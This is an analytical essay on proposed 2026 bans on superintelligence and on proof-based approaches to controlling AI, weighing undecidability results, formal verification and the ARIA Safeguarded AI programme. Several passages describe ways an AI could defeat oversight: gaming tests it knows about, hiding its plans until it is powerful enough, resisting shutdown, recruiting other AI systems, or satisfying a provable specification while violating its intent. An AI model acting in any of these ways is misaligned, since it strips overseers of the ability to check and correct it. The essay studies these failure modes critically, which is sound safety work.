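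In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders supports the ban by pointing out that the heads of the big AI companies admit they don't fully understand the technology and say they are losing control of it. He wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". That reason would no longer apply if people learned to control a superintelligence, but the ban would still cover it because the bill defines superintelligence by what it can do.

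Some of the bill's supporters also stop short of arguing for a permanent ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

Nobody can control a superintelligence now, and nobody should build a machine that could kill everyone unless somebody can control it. This argument supports a halt for now. Making the halt permanent requires a further premise, for which there are three plausible candidates.

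One argument for a permanent ban is that controlling superintelligence is impossible in principle, as Yampolskiy believes. But if he is right, a permanent ban adds little to a moratorium that lasts until somebody can control superintelligence, because that moratorium would never end. If he is wrong, the moratorium would end at the right time. Legislators who choose such a moratorium therefore don't need to settle whether control is possible.

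Another argument, which could justify a permanent ban, is that people should not build superintelligence even if they can control it, perhaps because whoever controlled it would have too much power. This argument is political and moral, and has nothing to do with the halting problem. Sanders hints at it when he attacks "Big Tech oligarchs."

The third premise is that nobody can be trusted to judge when the condition has been met. A government that feared losing a race, or depended on AI companies for growth, might accept weak evidence of control. Sanders comes closest to arguing this. His office lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. That is a good reason not to let companies judge their own safety. It justifies a ban with no provision for lifting it only if every other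 possible judge is as unreliable, and a legislature worried about that could require its own vote before the moratorium ended.

On the day of the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment, but he opposed a permanent ban by one country.

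### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Platkin and colleagues sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court on behalf of four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI. They write that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems" or to keep them from doing harm. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the company told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

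Like Sobel's statement, the claim about control is in the present tense. By itself, it would also justify stopping car makers, because no reliable method prevents cars from causing harm either. The nonprofits need the defendants' predictions of catastrophe to justify stopping AI companies but not car makers.

An injunction suits this kind of claim better than a permanent ban because California courts can modify or dissolve an injunction when the facts behind it change. A company that found a reliable method of control could ask for permission to resume.

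The nonprofits are also more likely than Hunt to have their case heard. Federal rules on standing don't bind California's courts. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. A judge could still decide that stopping an industry should be left to legislators.

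The Alliance for Secure AI had declined to endorse the Sanders bill two months earlier. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

### Foreign developers

President Trump describes superintelligence as a race that the United States must win, and some people in the tech industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a fair argument for regulation, but it doesn't address what Chinese developers would do during an American pause.

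Both bills would require their governments to seek a treaty. Until there is one, the British ban would not apply to activities wholly outside the UK. It could still affect London-based Google DeepMind, since activities count as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in the UK. Sobel admits that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself.

The strength of the objection depends on how likely a superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe, how likely a rival is to build one if the United States stops, and how much worse a catastrophe would be than the rival succeeding. As a rough calculation, suppose that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe with probability *p*, that the United States would certainly build one first if it continued, and that a rival would build one with probability *q* if the United States stopped. Stopping lowers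 the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *qp*, but it also gives the rival a *q*(1 − *p*) chance of getting a superintelligence that works. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 50%, the halt cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and gives the rival a 45% chance of success. Ignoring the benefits that the United States would give up, the halt is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as the rival succeeding. If *q* is 100%, a unilateral halt doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

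A proof of impossibility would help the sponsors most on this point. If nobody could ever control a superintelligence and losing control were fatal, *p* would be close to 100%, and the rival would have almost no chance of winning anything. Someone who thinks that control is merely difficult has to take the race more seriously. Trump's claim that the United States leads China "by a lot" weakens his case, though, because a country that is far ahead can pause with less risk of being overtaken.

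### Enforcement and concentrated power

Within one country, a regulator could start by looking for chips. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would occupy 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a month at typical efficiency, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. But a fixed limit on operations gets weaker as training methods improve. If developers could get the same abilities from a tenth of the operations, 1,000 chips could do the training in the same time.

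MIRI's researchers tried to address this in a draft treaty they published in 2025. They proposed a lower limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and restrictions on research into more efficient training. These measures would make cheating harder but would also put many more people under surveillance, including researchers who had never trained a large model.

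Opponents of a halt worry about giving governments such powers. Under the British draft, inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without letting its developer watch. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the company had broken no law, and could renew the order repeatedly. An unscrupulous government might use these powers to favour certain companies or to keep the most capable AI for itself.

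The draft partly protects against this. Its prohibitions bind the Crown, so government agencies could not legally build a superintelligence either. The Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for each renewal, though Parliament would not have to vote on it. Sanders would answer that power is already concentrating in a handful of companies. He is right, but that supports placing careful limits on the regulator more than it supports ignoring the problem.

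### Safety research and timing

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a halt would damage safety research. She wrote that researchers learn about alignment by experimenting on capable models, and that they had made much less progress when they could only theorise. Her objection has some force against any long halt, but the American pause concerns the development of advanced systems, so researchers could presumably keep studying existing models, which still pose many unsolved problems.

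Belrose's objection is more damaging to the British draft. Safety testers sometimes train a model to be better at hacking to find out how dangerous it could be if misused. Under the draft, deliberately producing a material improvement in that skill counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence. The ban on automated AI research also covers AI systems that design evaluation methods without a person's approval at each stage, so it would restrict automated safety research too. Parliament could fix this by exempting safety work, but companies would then have a reason to describe more of their research as safety work.

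Others think any ban is premature. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2024 that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI smarter than people. That comparison is harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into another company's systems. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, by contrast, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that governments should ban human reproductive cloning before anyone had achieved it, partly to establish that they could control biotechnology at all. His reasoning applies even more strongly to a machine that might resist being switched off, because a law passed after its creation could be useless. LeCun's worry still has some merit, since early rules can target the wrong design.

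In December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, acknowledged considerable uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence but said that people must take the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that when Sobel introduced his bill, the British government said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel had already proposed a narrower measure, a power to shut down dangerous AI, but he doubts that it would work on a superintelligence. Without the government's support, his bill is unlikely to become law. Few private members' bills do, according to Pinsent Masons, because they get so little parliamentary time.

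## What the authors of recent undecidability proofs recommend

Several researchers who recently published impossibility results about AI do not call for a halt, unlike the bills and lawsuits of 2026, which would stop superintelligence but cite no theorem. The researchers start from similar limits but recommend different things: building AI from parts that have proofs, certifying only systems that no longer change, choosing between limited capability and unprovable risk, keeping many AI systems in competition, or policing AI as societies police people. Their recommendations differ mostly because they hold different beliefs about engineering, society and AI itself.

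### Building from parts that already have proofs

Melo and colleagues want developers to build safety into a system's design instead of training the system first and trying to check it afterwards. Their method relies on a program they call a judge, which decides whether the AI's output is acceptable for a given input. They assume that a correct judge already exists.

The developer then chooses a few simple components and a few ways of combining them. If each component satisfies the judge, and each way of combining them preserves that property, everything built from them also satisfies the judge, just as adding even numbers always gives an even number. The developer can build infinitely many safe systems this way.

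Their most practical design requires proof only that the AI model always finishes running. The judge inspects the model's output, and if the judge rejects it, the system substitutes a standard output that the judge accepts. For example, a model that estimates the probability that a photo shows a cat might return 1.3, which is not a probability. A final step that forces every answer into the range from 0 to 1 prevents this, although the estimate may still be wrong.

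The model has to finish because the judge can't inspect an output that never arrives. A language model normally stops when it produces an end marker, but nobody can guarantee that it will, so developers cap the length of its output. An agent's outer loop needs a cap too, and Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Another of their suggestions is to give the agent a goal that makes running on unattractive:

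*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*)

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, and *C*(*t*) is a cost that rises with running time *t* until it exceeds every possible reward. They compare an AI without such a limit to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it.

The counter is much better than the cost. It stops the program whatever the program is trying to do, while the cost works only if the program pursues *U*. The paper set out to solve the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers wrote down.

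Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system guaranteed to stop may still do harm before it stops, so somebody still has to check it. To keep the check practical, they suggest limiting the work to about 2<sup>80</sup> steps and the number of final states to about 32, few enough for specialists to examine each one. A large data centre could manage 2<sup>80</sup> steps, which is about a tenth of the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the American bill's pause would begin. But a checker that tried every input, at one step each, could cover only inputs of up to 80 bits, or ten characters of text. For longer inputs, developers would need the filter or a proof that covers many inputs at once.

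The filter slows the system down because the judge has to run on every output, and substituting standard outputs makes the system less accurate. The filter also needs an acceptable standard output for every input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a self-driving car on a motorway has no equivalent, since braking, swerving and carrying on can each be the wrong choice. And a judge that checks one output at a time might approve a thousand harmless-looking emails that together amount to fraud.

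The recommendation depends most on the assumption that somebody can write the judge. Melo and colleagues call this the main difficulty in practice and leave it to others. Writing a judge is easy for the cat detector, but nobody has written one for "does not harm people". AI companies use filters meant to recognise harmful outputs, but these are trained on examples and can make mistakes, so they offer no guarantee. A reader who thinks nobody will ever write a correct judge could accept every theorem in the paper and still support a halt.

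### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the developer with one system

Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite machines that always stop does not solve the problem. He relies on a theorem about first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every object has a successor". Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine, for every such statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with specified relations between them.

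The proof turns the run of a program into a table, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. For any program, one can write a statement with these parts:

- The top row contains the program's starting data.
- Each later row follows from the one above by the program's rules.
- In some row, the program has stopped.

If the program stops, the table of its run is a finite structure that makes the statement true, and if it runs forever, no finite structure does. An algorithm that could tell whether a statement is true in at least one finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem. So would an algorithm that could tell whether a statement is true in every finite structure, because a statement is true in all of them exactly when its negation is true in none.

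Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration. He concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations, even though exhaustive search can check any one of them.

Like Turing's theorem, this one rules out only a universal method, so it does not affect a developer who needs to certify one system on known hardware. It even allows some proofs that cover all finite machines at once. For example, a short proof can show that a program written to count to ten and stop will do so on every machine large enough to run it.

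The theorem also does not apply to Melo and colleagues' filter, because the filter inspects only the outputs the system produces and never searches through possible machines.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that a useful guarantee would have to cover whatever an AGI rewrote itself into. His case against the finite approach therefore depends on his separate result about self-modification.

### Certificates for systems that rewrite themselves

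Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its successor. He assumes, among other things, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He then proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same safety status after the update" rather than to "is safe".

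He infers from this that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the update. His own example of an update rule shows that the inference is wrong. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update deletes all its answers except the one to input 0. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe can predict the result. The theorem holds in this case only because nobody can tell which programs are safe to begin with. The inference does hold for some other rules, such as one that switches on a dormant part of the program that could contain any computation.

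Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This does not follow either. Suppose each update to a program adds 1 to the number it displays, and the program is safe whenever that number is not 7. A program that displays 6 becomes unsafe at its first update. A program that starts at 8 keeps changing forever, yet it is easy to prove that it will never display 7. This example meets all the conditions of his theorem. An AGI would be far harder to analyse, but the theorem does not show that the analysis must fail.

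Developers can also avoid predicting future versions. They can write the next version, leave it switched off, and install it only if a sound checker certifies it. If the first version is safe and every later version needs a certificate before it runs, no unsafe version runs.

Gumbau Mezquita objects to recertifying a system after each change, arguing that nobody can do this before the change and that separate certificates never add up to a lasting one. But the code of a new version exists before anyone runs it, so it can be checked first. If no version runs until it passes, the certificates do add up. The checker may still return "don't know" for every proposed improvement, which would keep the system safe but stop it from improving. The rule also fails if the system can install updates without the check, and it suits occasional releases better than an AI that learns from every conversation.

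His objection to replacing proof with test scores is stronger. In a scheme he thinks resembles current industry practice, testers certify a system with 99.9% confidence, let it change once, then certify it again. He constructs a sequence of programs in which each version passes every existing test but fails on the next input. The testers add that input to their tests, but the next version fails one input later. He admits that such a sequence is unlikely to arise by accident, but an AI that knew the tests could produce one deliberately.

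He thinks having one AI supervise another does not help. A weak supervisor would miss some violations, and a supervisor strong enough to catch them all would be another AGI that needs supervision. This argument assumes that a checker has to be as capable as the system it checks, but he describes an exception called proof-carrying code, in which the AI must attach a proof of safety before it acts and a simple program checks the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can stay simple and fixed. However, the AI has to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long.

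His statement that only narrow AI can be certified safe forever depends on an unusual definition of "narrow". In his argument about self-modification, a system is narrow once its behaviour stops changing. A superintelligence that never rewrote itself would therefore be narrow, and so would a current language model that its developers left unchanged. Yampolskiy uses the word for systems trained to do a single job. A law that allowed only narrow AI would be strict under Yampolskiy's definition, but under the first it would permit almost any system that nobody updated.

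Gumbau Mezquita does not propose such a law. He writes that choosing among the available safeguards means giving up some freedom to self-modify, some speed or some certainty. He also writes that whether a particular system will ever turn unsafe is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

### Limiting capability, accepting risk or finding new methods

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives developers three options: limit AI to what they can verify, build more capable systems and accept a risk they cannot verify, or invent methods that make systems safe by construction. The paper doesn't recommend one over the others. It claims that mathematics forces developers to choose one of the three, but most of the mathematics is flawed.

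The paper starts with an informal paradox. Developers use machine learning because nobody can write down all the rules for behaving well in the real world. Yao argues that teaching an AI those rules through examples would require a complete set, which nobody could assemble without already knowing the rules. This reasoning would also imply that no AI could learn to recognise cats, since nobody can write down the rules for that either. AI systems do learn this, because they can generalise from incomplete examples. They generalise imperfectly, so the paradox is a reason to doubt that learned safety will ever be perfect, but it doesn't show how far short it will fall.

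The soundest theorem is about verification. Its proof uses a logical formula with *m* true-or-false variables and an AI that takes values for those variables as input. The AI behaves safely exactly when the values make the formula true, and it is perfectly safe if all 2<sup>*m*</sup> combinations do. Checking whether they all do is coNP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long as *m* grows. If any combination makes the formula false, the AI fails on at least one input in 2<sup>*m*</sup>. The proof therefore shows that verification is hard for any tolerated error rate below 2<sup>−*m*</sup>.

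Yao expects society to tolerate no more than one error in a billion from powerful AI, and claims that it is impossible in practice to check whether any sufficiently complex system meets this standard. But the theorem's threshold, 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, shrinks as systems get more complex. It falls below one in a billion at *m* = 30, so the proof covers the standard only for formulas with up to 29 variables. Those have at most 537 million combinations of values, which an ordinary computer can try one by one.

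For larger systems, testers could try randomly chosen inputs. If about three billion produced no failure, testers could be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a billion. Such a test would be very expensive for a language model. It would also reveal little about how the model handles inputs carefully chosen by attackers, or how it behaves outside tests if it can recognise them. These are serious problems, but the theorem doesn't address them.

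Yao also argues that safe systems are too rare for training to find. One theorem states that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe. The proof claims that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe. This is false for a network with a safety margin, since a small enough change uses up only part of the margin.

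The paper's own experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 random policies of a simple kind, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard level below the chosen limit of 1%. If the safe set had measure zero, the expected number would have been zero. A further theorem extends the claim to every error tolerance above zero, but its proof makes a basic mistake. It treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, which is like saying that everyone under two metres tall is also under one and a half.

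Another calculation assumes that exactly one of an AI's possible behaviours is safe. With four-bit inputs and yes-or-no outputs, that would be one behaviour in 65,536, and the fraction shrinks very fast as inputs get longer. But there are usually many safe behaviours, since a chatbot can answer a harmless question in countless ways. Safe behaviours can also be rare without being hard to find. Almost every string of letters is gibberish, but language models write good sentences because training steers them towards sentences rather than picking strings at random.

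Without these theorems, the paper's argument depends on the judgement that an AI's chance of failure must approach zero as it becomes more powerful. To show why even one error in a billion decisions might be too many, Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second would fail catastrophically every 11.6 days. This calculation treats every error as a catastrophe, an assumption that also inflates predictions of certain extinction from compounding errors. Still, it is reasonable to demand a very low risk from a system that could kill millions of people. Anyone who agrees, and who recognises that current methods can't demonstrate such a low risk, has to choose among the paper's three options even without the theorems.

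### Letting misaligned systems compete

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, conclude from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that perfect alignment is impossible. They recommend using misalignment by having many AI systems with different goals compete, so that no single system dominates. People could then side with whichever systems were closest to human interests.

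Their main argument for diversity is that if the systems have unrelated goals, the chance that all of them act harmfully at the same time falls exponentially as the number of systems grows. Suppose ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of acting harmfully. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65%, and it rises with every system added.

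Diversity protects people only if the other systems can stop a harmful one in time. That depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Nine well-behaved systems could probably expose one that spread false rumours, but they might not be able to recall a virus it had released. The systems might also fail together, because developers train many of them on similar data. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concede that nobody can prove whether such systems will converge on the same behaviour.

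They tested the idea by having language models debate ethical questions. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), a journal article, reports ten debates in two versions, on subjects such as euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth, and analyses 1,029 comments. In one version, ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok and Meta's LLaMA debated with a human expert assigned to provoke them. In the other, the participants were open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers instructed two of these, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to argue for contrarian or extreme positions. A debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row.

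To detect changes of opinion, the researchers gave each comment a stability score. Meaning counted for 40% of the score, emotional tone for 30%, and text complexity for 30%. A sharp change from earlier comments lowered the score, and a large enough drop counted as a change of opinion.

The group with ChatGPT-4 stayed mostly positive and seldom changed its opinions, although LLaMA gave way to the human more than the others did. The open models changed their opinions often, mainly under the influence of the two provocateurs, and their comments covered a wider range of ideas. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that this diversity makes a population of AI systems more resilient.

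The experiment did not test resilience, because no system in it tried to cause harm and none had to stop another from doing so. The scores are also a crude measure of opinion, since a model that repeated the same view at greater length and in a gloomier tone would score as if its view had changed. The two groups differed both in their models and in who provoked them, so the results can't show which difference mattered.

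The main finding could support the opposite conclusion. If two subversive models can sway most of the others in a debate, a hostile AI might recruit allies in the same way. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues partly recognise this danger, warning that the open models' variability could lead to misalignment if nobody controls it.

At the end of the journal article, they state their belief that AI is unlikely to develop its own intention to harm people and that the main danger comes from people who misuse it, which helps explain their optimism. Someone who agrees may be comfortable with a large population of imperfectly aligned systems, but someone who expects a superintelligence to seek power would see it as many chances for disaster. The proof that perfect alignment is impossible gives no reason to prefer either view.

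### Policing AI as societies police people

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues from the limits of evidence rather than computation. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules an AI might have learned. The first is to tell humans the truth, and the second is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Both produce the same behaviour until then, so no earlier test could tell them apart. Arvan argues that there are infinitely many rules like the second, and that researchers can therefore never reliably establish that an AI is aligned, whether they test its behaviour or study its inner workings.

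The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this version of the problem of induction famous in the 1950s, when he asked why people expect emeralds to stay green after some future date. The problem, like Stop AI's argument about permanent safety, applies to everything people learn from experience. A hypothesis can also have infinitely many versions and still be unlikely. There are infinitely many numbers between 0.999 and 1, but a number chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has only a one in a thousand chance of falling in that range.

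Arvan also gives a better reason for his worry, which is that an AI, unlike an emerald, could have a motive to hide what it will do until nobody can stop it. He is right that researchers can examine the inside of a model in only a small share of possible situations. But a careful search that found no hidden plan would make it less likely that one exists, though it wouldn't rule one out.

Arvan recommends treating AI as societies treat people. Nobody can prove that a neighbour will never commit a crime, but police, armed forces and social practices reward good behaviour, deter bad behaviour and correct offenders. He thinks AI can become "adequately aligned" only this way.

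This assumes that AI will respond to deterrence as people do, which Arvan's own argument gives us reason to doubt. An AI that respects the police behaves exactly like one that is waiting until it can defeat them. Deterrence also works on people partly because they have things to lose, and an AI may not. It works partly because people are roughly equal in power, too, and Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence would end that equality.

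The recommendation makes more sense for AI systems that people can still find and shut down, and governments could also penalize the companies that build and run them. Arvan does not call for a halt. But if deterrence is the only protection, and it works only on systems weaker than the society that polices them, that is a strong argument against building anything stronger.

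## Building only systems that can be formally verified

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose that powerful computers run only programs that carry a proof that they meet agreed safety requirements. A proof holds however intelligent the system is, whereas police can deter only those they can overpower. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a superintelligence might outwit people in every other way, but "it can't do what is provably impossible".

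A year later both men joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe systems with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states precisely which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

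### A machine press with eight states

Suppose a factory press has a door, a lock on the door, and a motor. The door is open or closed, the lock is on or off, and the motor is running or stopped, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The press starts with the door closed, the lock off and the motor stopped. The world model consists of three rules:

- A worker may open or close the door at any time, unless the lock is on.
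- The controller may turn the lock on only when the door is closed, and off only when the motor is stopped.
- The controller may start the motor only when the lock is on, and may stop it at any time.

The specification is that the motor never runs while the door is open. To check it, the verifier follows every permitted move from the starting state:

| Door | Lock | Motor | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
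| Closed | Off | Stopped | Open the door, or turn the lock on |
| Open | Off | Stopped | Close the door |
| Closed | On | Stopped | Turn the lock off, or start the motor |
| Closed | On | Running | Stop the motor |

Every move from these four states leads to another of the four, so the press can never reach any other state. In all four, the motor is off whenever the door is open, so the controller meets its specification whatever the worker does with the door.

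This method soon becomes impractical, because each added bit can double the number of states. Adding a warning lamp to the press brings the total to 16, and 20 more on-off components bring it to about 17 million. A 64-bit counter for finished parts has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> values by itself. A verifier checking a billion of them per second would need nearly 600 years.

A good proof avoids the count by using a statement such as "if the motor is running, the lock is on, and if the lock is on, the door is closed". This is true at the start, and none of the three rules can make it false, so it is always true. It also implies the specification. The statement does not involve the lamp or the counter, so the proof stays the same length however many such parts the press has. Anyone can check the statement in a minute once somebody has thought of it.

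### Checking a proof and finding one

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proofs being easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so searching for the right one can take impossibly long. Checking a finished proof takes time roughly proportional to its length. Metamath, a system that can express nearly all of modern mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of code.

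Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof checker, which only has to decide whether a particular text is a valid proof about a particular program. In Pérez-Acle's terms, the set *A* of admitted programs contains those submitted with a valid proof. The difficulty lies instead in finding the proof, and that search may never succeed.

An untrusted AI can be used to find the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write both the program and its proof, but never the checker. Even a hostile AI could then supply useful software, unless it found a gap in the specification or the world model. For example, a valid proof that a press is safe would not protect a worker who had climbed inside and closed the door if the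 specification or world model left out that possibility.

To enforce the rule, Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that cannot run unproven code, together with sensors that detect tampering and erase the chips' cryptographic keys. They would use this hardware first for nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then for the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. Similar hardware in a DNA synthesiser would block dangerous orders even if an AI had persuaded a person to place them.

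Their claim that this is the only path to controllable AGI is weaker. They argue that if a safety property of a machine with finitely many states has no proof, something can violate it. This is true, because if the machine were safe, a list of all its reachable states would prove it. But the list might be too long for anyone to write down, so a system whose developer has found no proof may still be safe, like Pérez-Acle's uncertified programs.

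### Proofs of software in 2026

For decades, formal verification was too expensive for nearly all software. Its best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs on a computer may do). Verifying it took 20 person-years and, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That proof showed that the kernel meets its specification. In August 2026 the company Proofcraft (2026) finished a further proof for 64-bit Arm chips, showing that seL4 also prevents an application from learning information without authorisation.

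AI has since made proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of computer-checked proof in 11 days. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

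EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact property. The proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries. For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, and it does so without:

- a crash
- a memory-safety error, such as writing to memory that the program should not touch
- a failed assertion, which is a check that a programmer has written into the code.

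All this holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. There are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> possible inputs of that size, so no amount of testing could have established the same thing. The proofs also show that these programs halt on these inputs, since a program that exits normally has stopped running.

The property is still narrow. An image library that turned every photograph upside down could satisfy it. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use. Comparing them with seL4's 20 person-years therefore makes Claude's results look somewhat better than they are, because the seL4 proof covers what the kernel does as well as whether it crashes. The work required has still fallen enormously, and on more than one chip design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about the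 entire run of a Linux program on x86, the type of chip in most desktop computers and servers.

None of these proofs is about a neural network. Although Claude can prove that an image library never crashes, nobody has a comparable proof about Claude itself. The nearest result is for a much smaller network that had learned to add, which Tegmark describes in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. An automated tool worked out the network's method and rewrote it as ordinary code, and his team then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers the network had never seen.

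### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of the idea is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme set out to build a shared language for world models and specifications, with tools to check the proofs. David Dalrymple, first author on "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", led it at first. He hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what the AI proposes.

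The plan has changed considerably. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled research that would have trained AI for this work because he expected commercial models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* reports that the £18 million meant for the cancelled research has gone into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also writes there that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on Android phones and systems for containing AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027.

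Ammann writes that it may not be tractable to prove directly that a neural network in charge of a power grid will keep it stable. One alternative is to train a second network to produce a certificate. The certificate is a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches a safe resting point, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If such a quantity exists, the system must settle at that point. Finding one for a power grid is very hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier. This might work for a grid, where engineers agree on what "stable" means.

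### Writing down "harmless"

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can write an adequate specification or world model for the dangers that matter most. Making proofs easier to produce does not solve this. Fermat's last theorem takes one line to state, and programmers agree on what a crash is, but "does not harm people" has no comparable definition.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a draft definition, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. The definition works when the press crushes a worker's hand, because the default is an uninjured hand and the controller could have kept the motor off. It is harder to apply if an AI runs a delivery service so cheaply that it puts a local shop out of business. The AI has harmed the shopkeeper if the default is that the shopkeeper stays in business,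 but not if the default is whatever happens in a competitive market, and choosing between these defaults is not a mathematical question. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

World models are a separate problem because they can require scientific knowledge that doesn't exist yet. One example in their paper is an AI that verifies, for a given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. To do this for an unfamiliar virus, the world model would have to predict what the virus does in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple bacterial cell, a notable achievement. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, compares the demand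 to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that considerably, but it would have to advance the biology as well as write proofs faster.

An easier specification would be that the synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. Engineers could probably prove that today, and it would be worth having. But a terrorist with a capable AI could design a pathogen that was not on the list. In proposals of this kind, the property that engineers can prove is often weaker than the one people want, and an AI trying to get around the rule will look for actions that satisfy the first property but violate the second.

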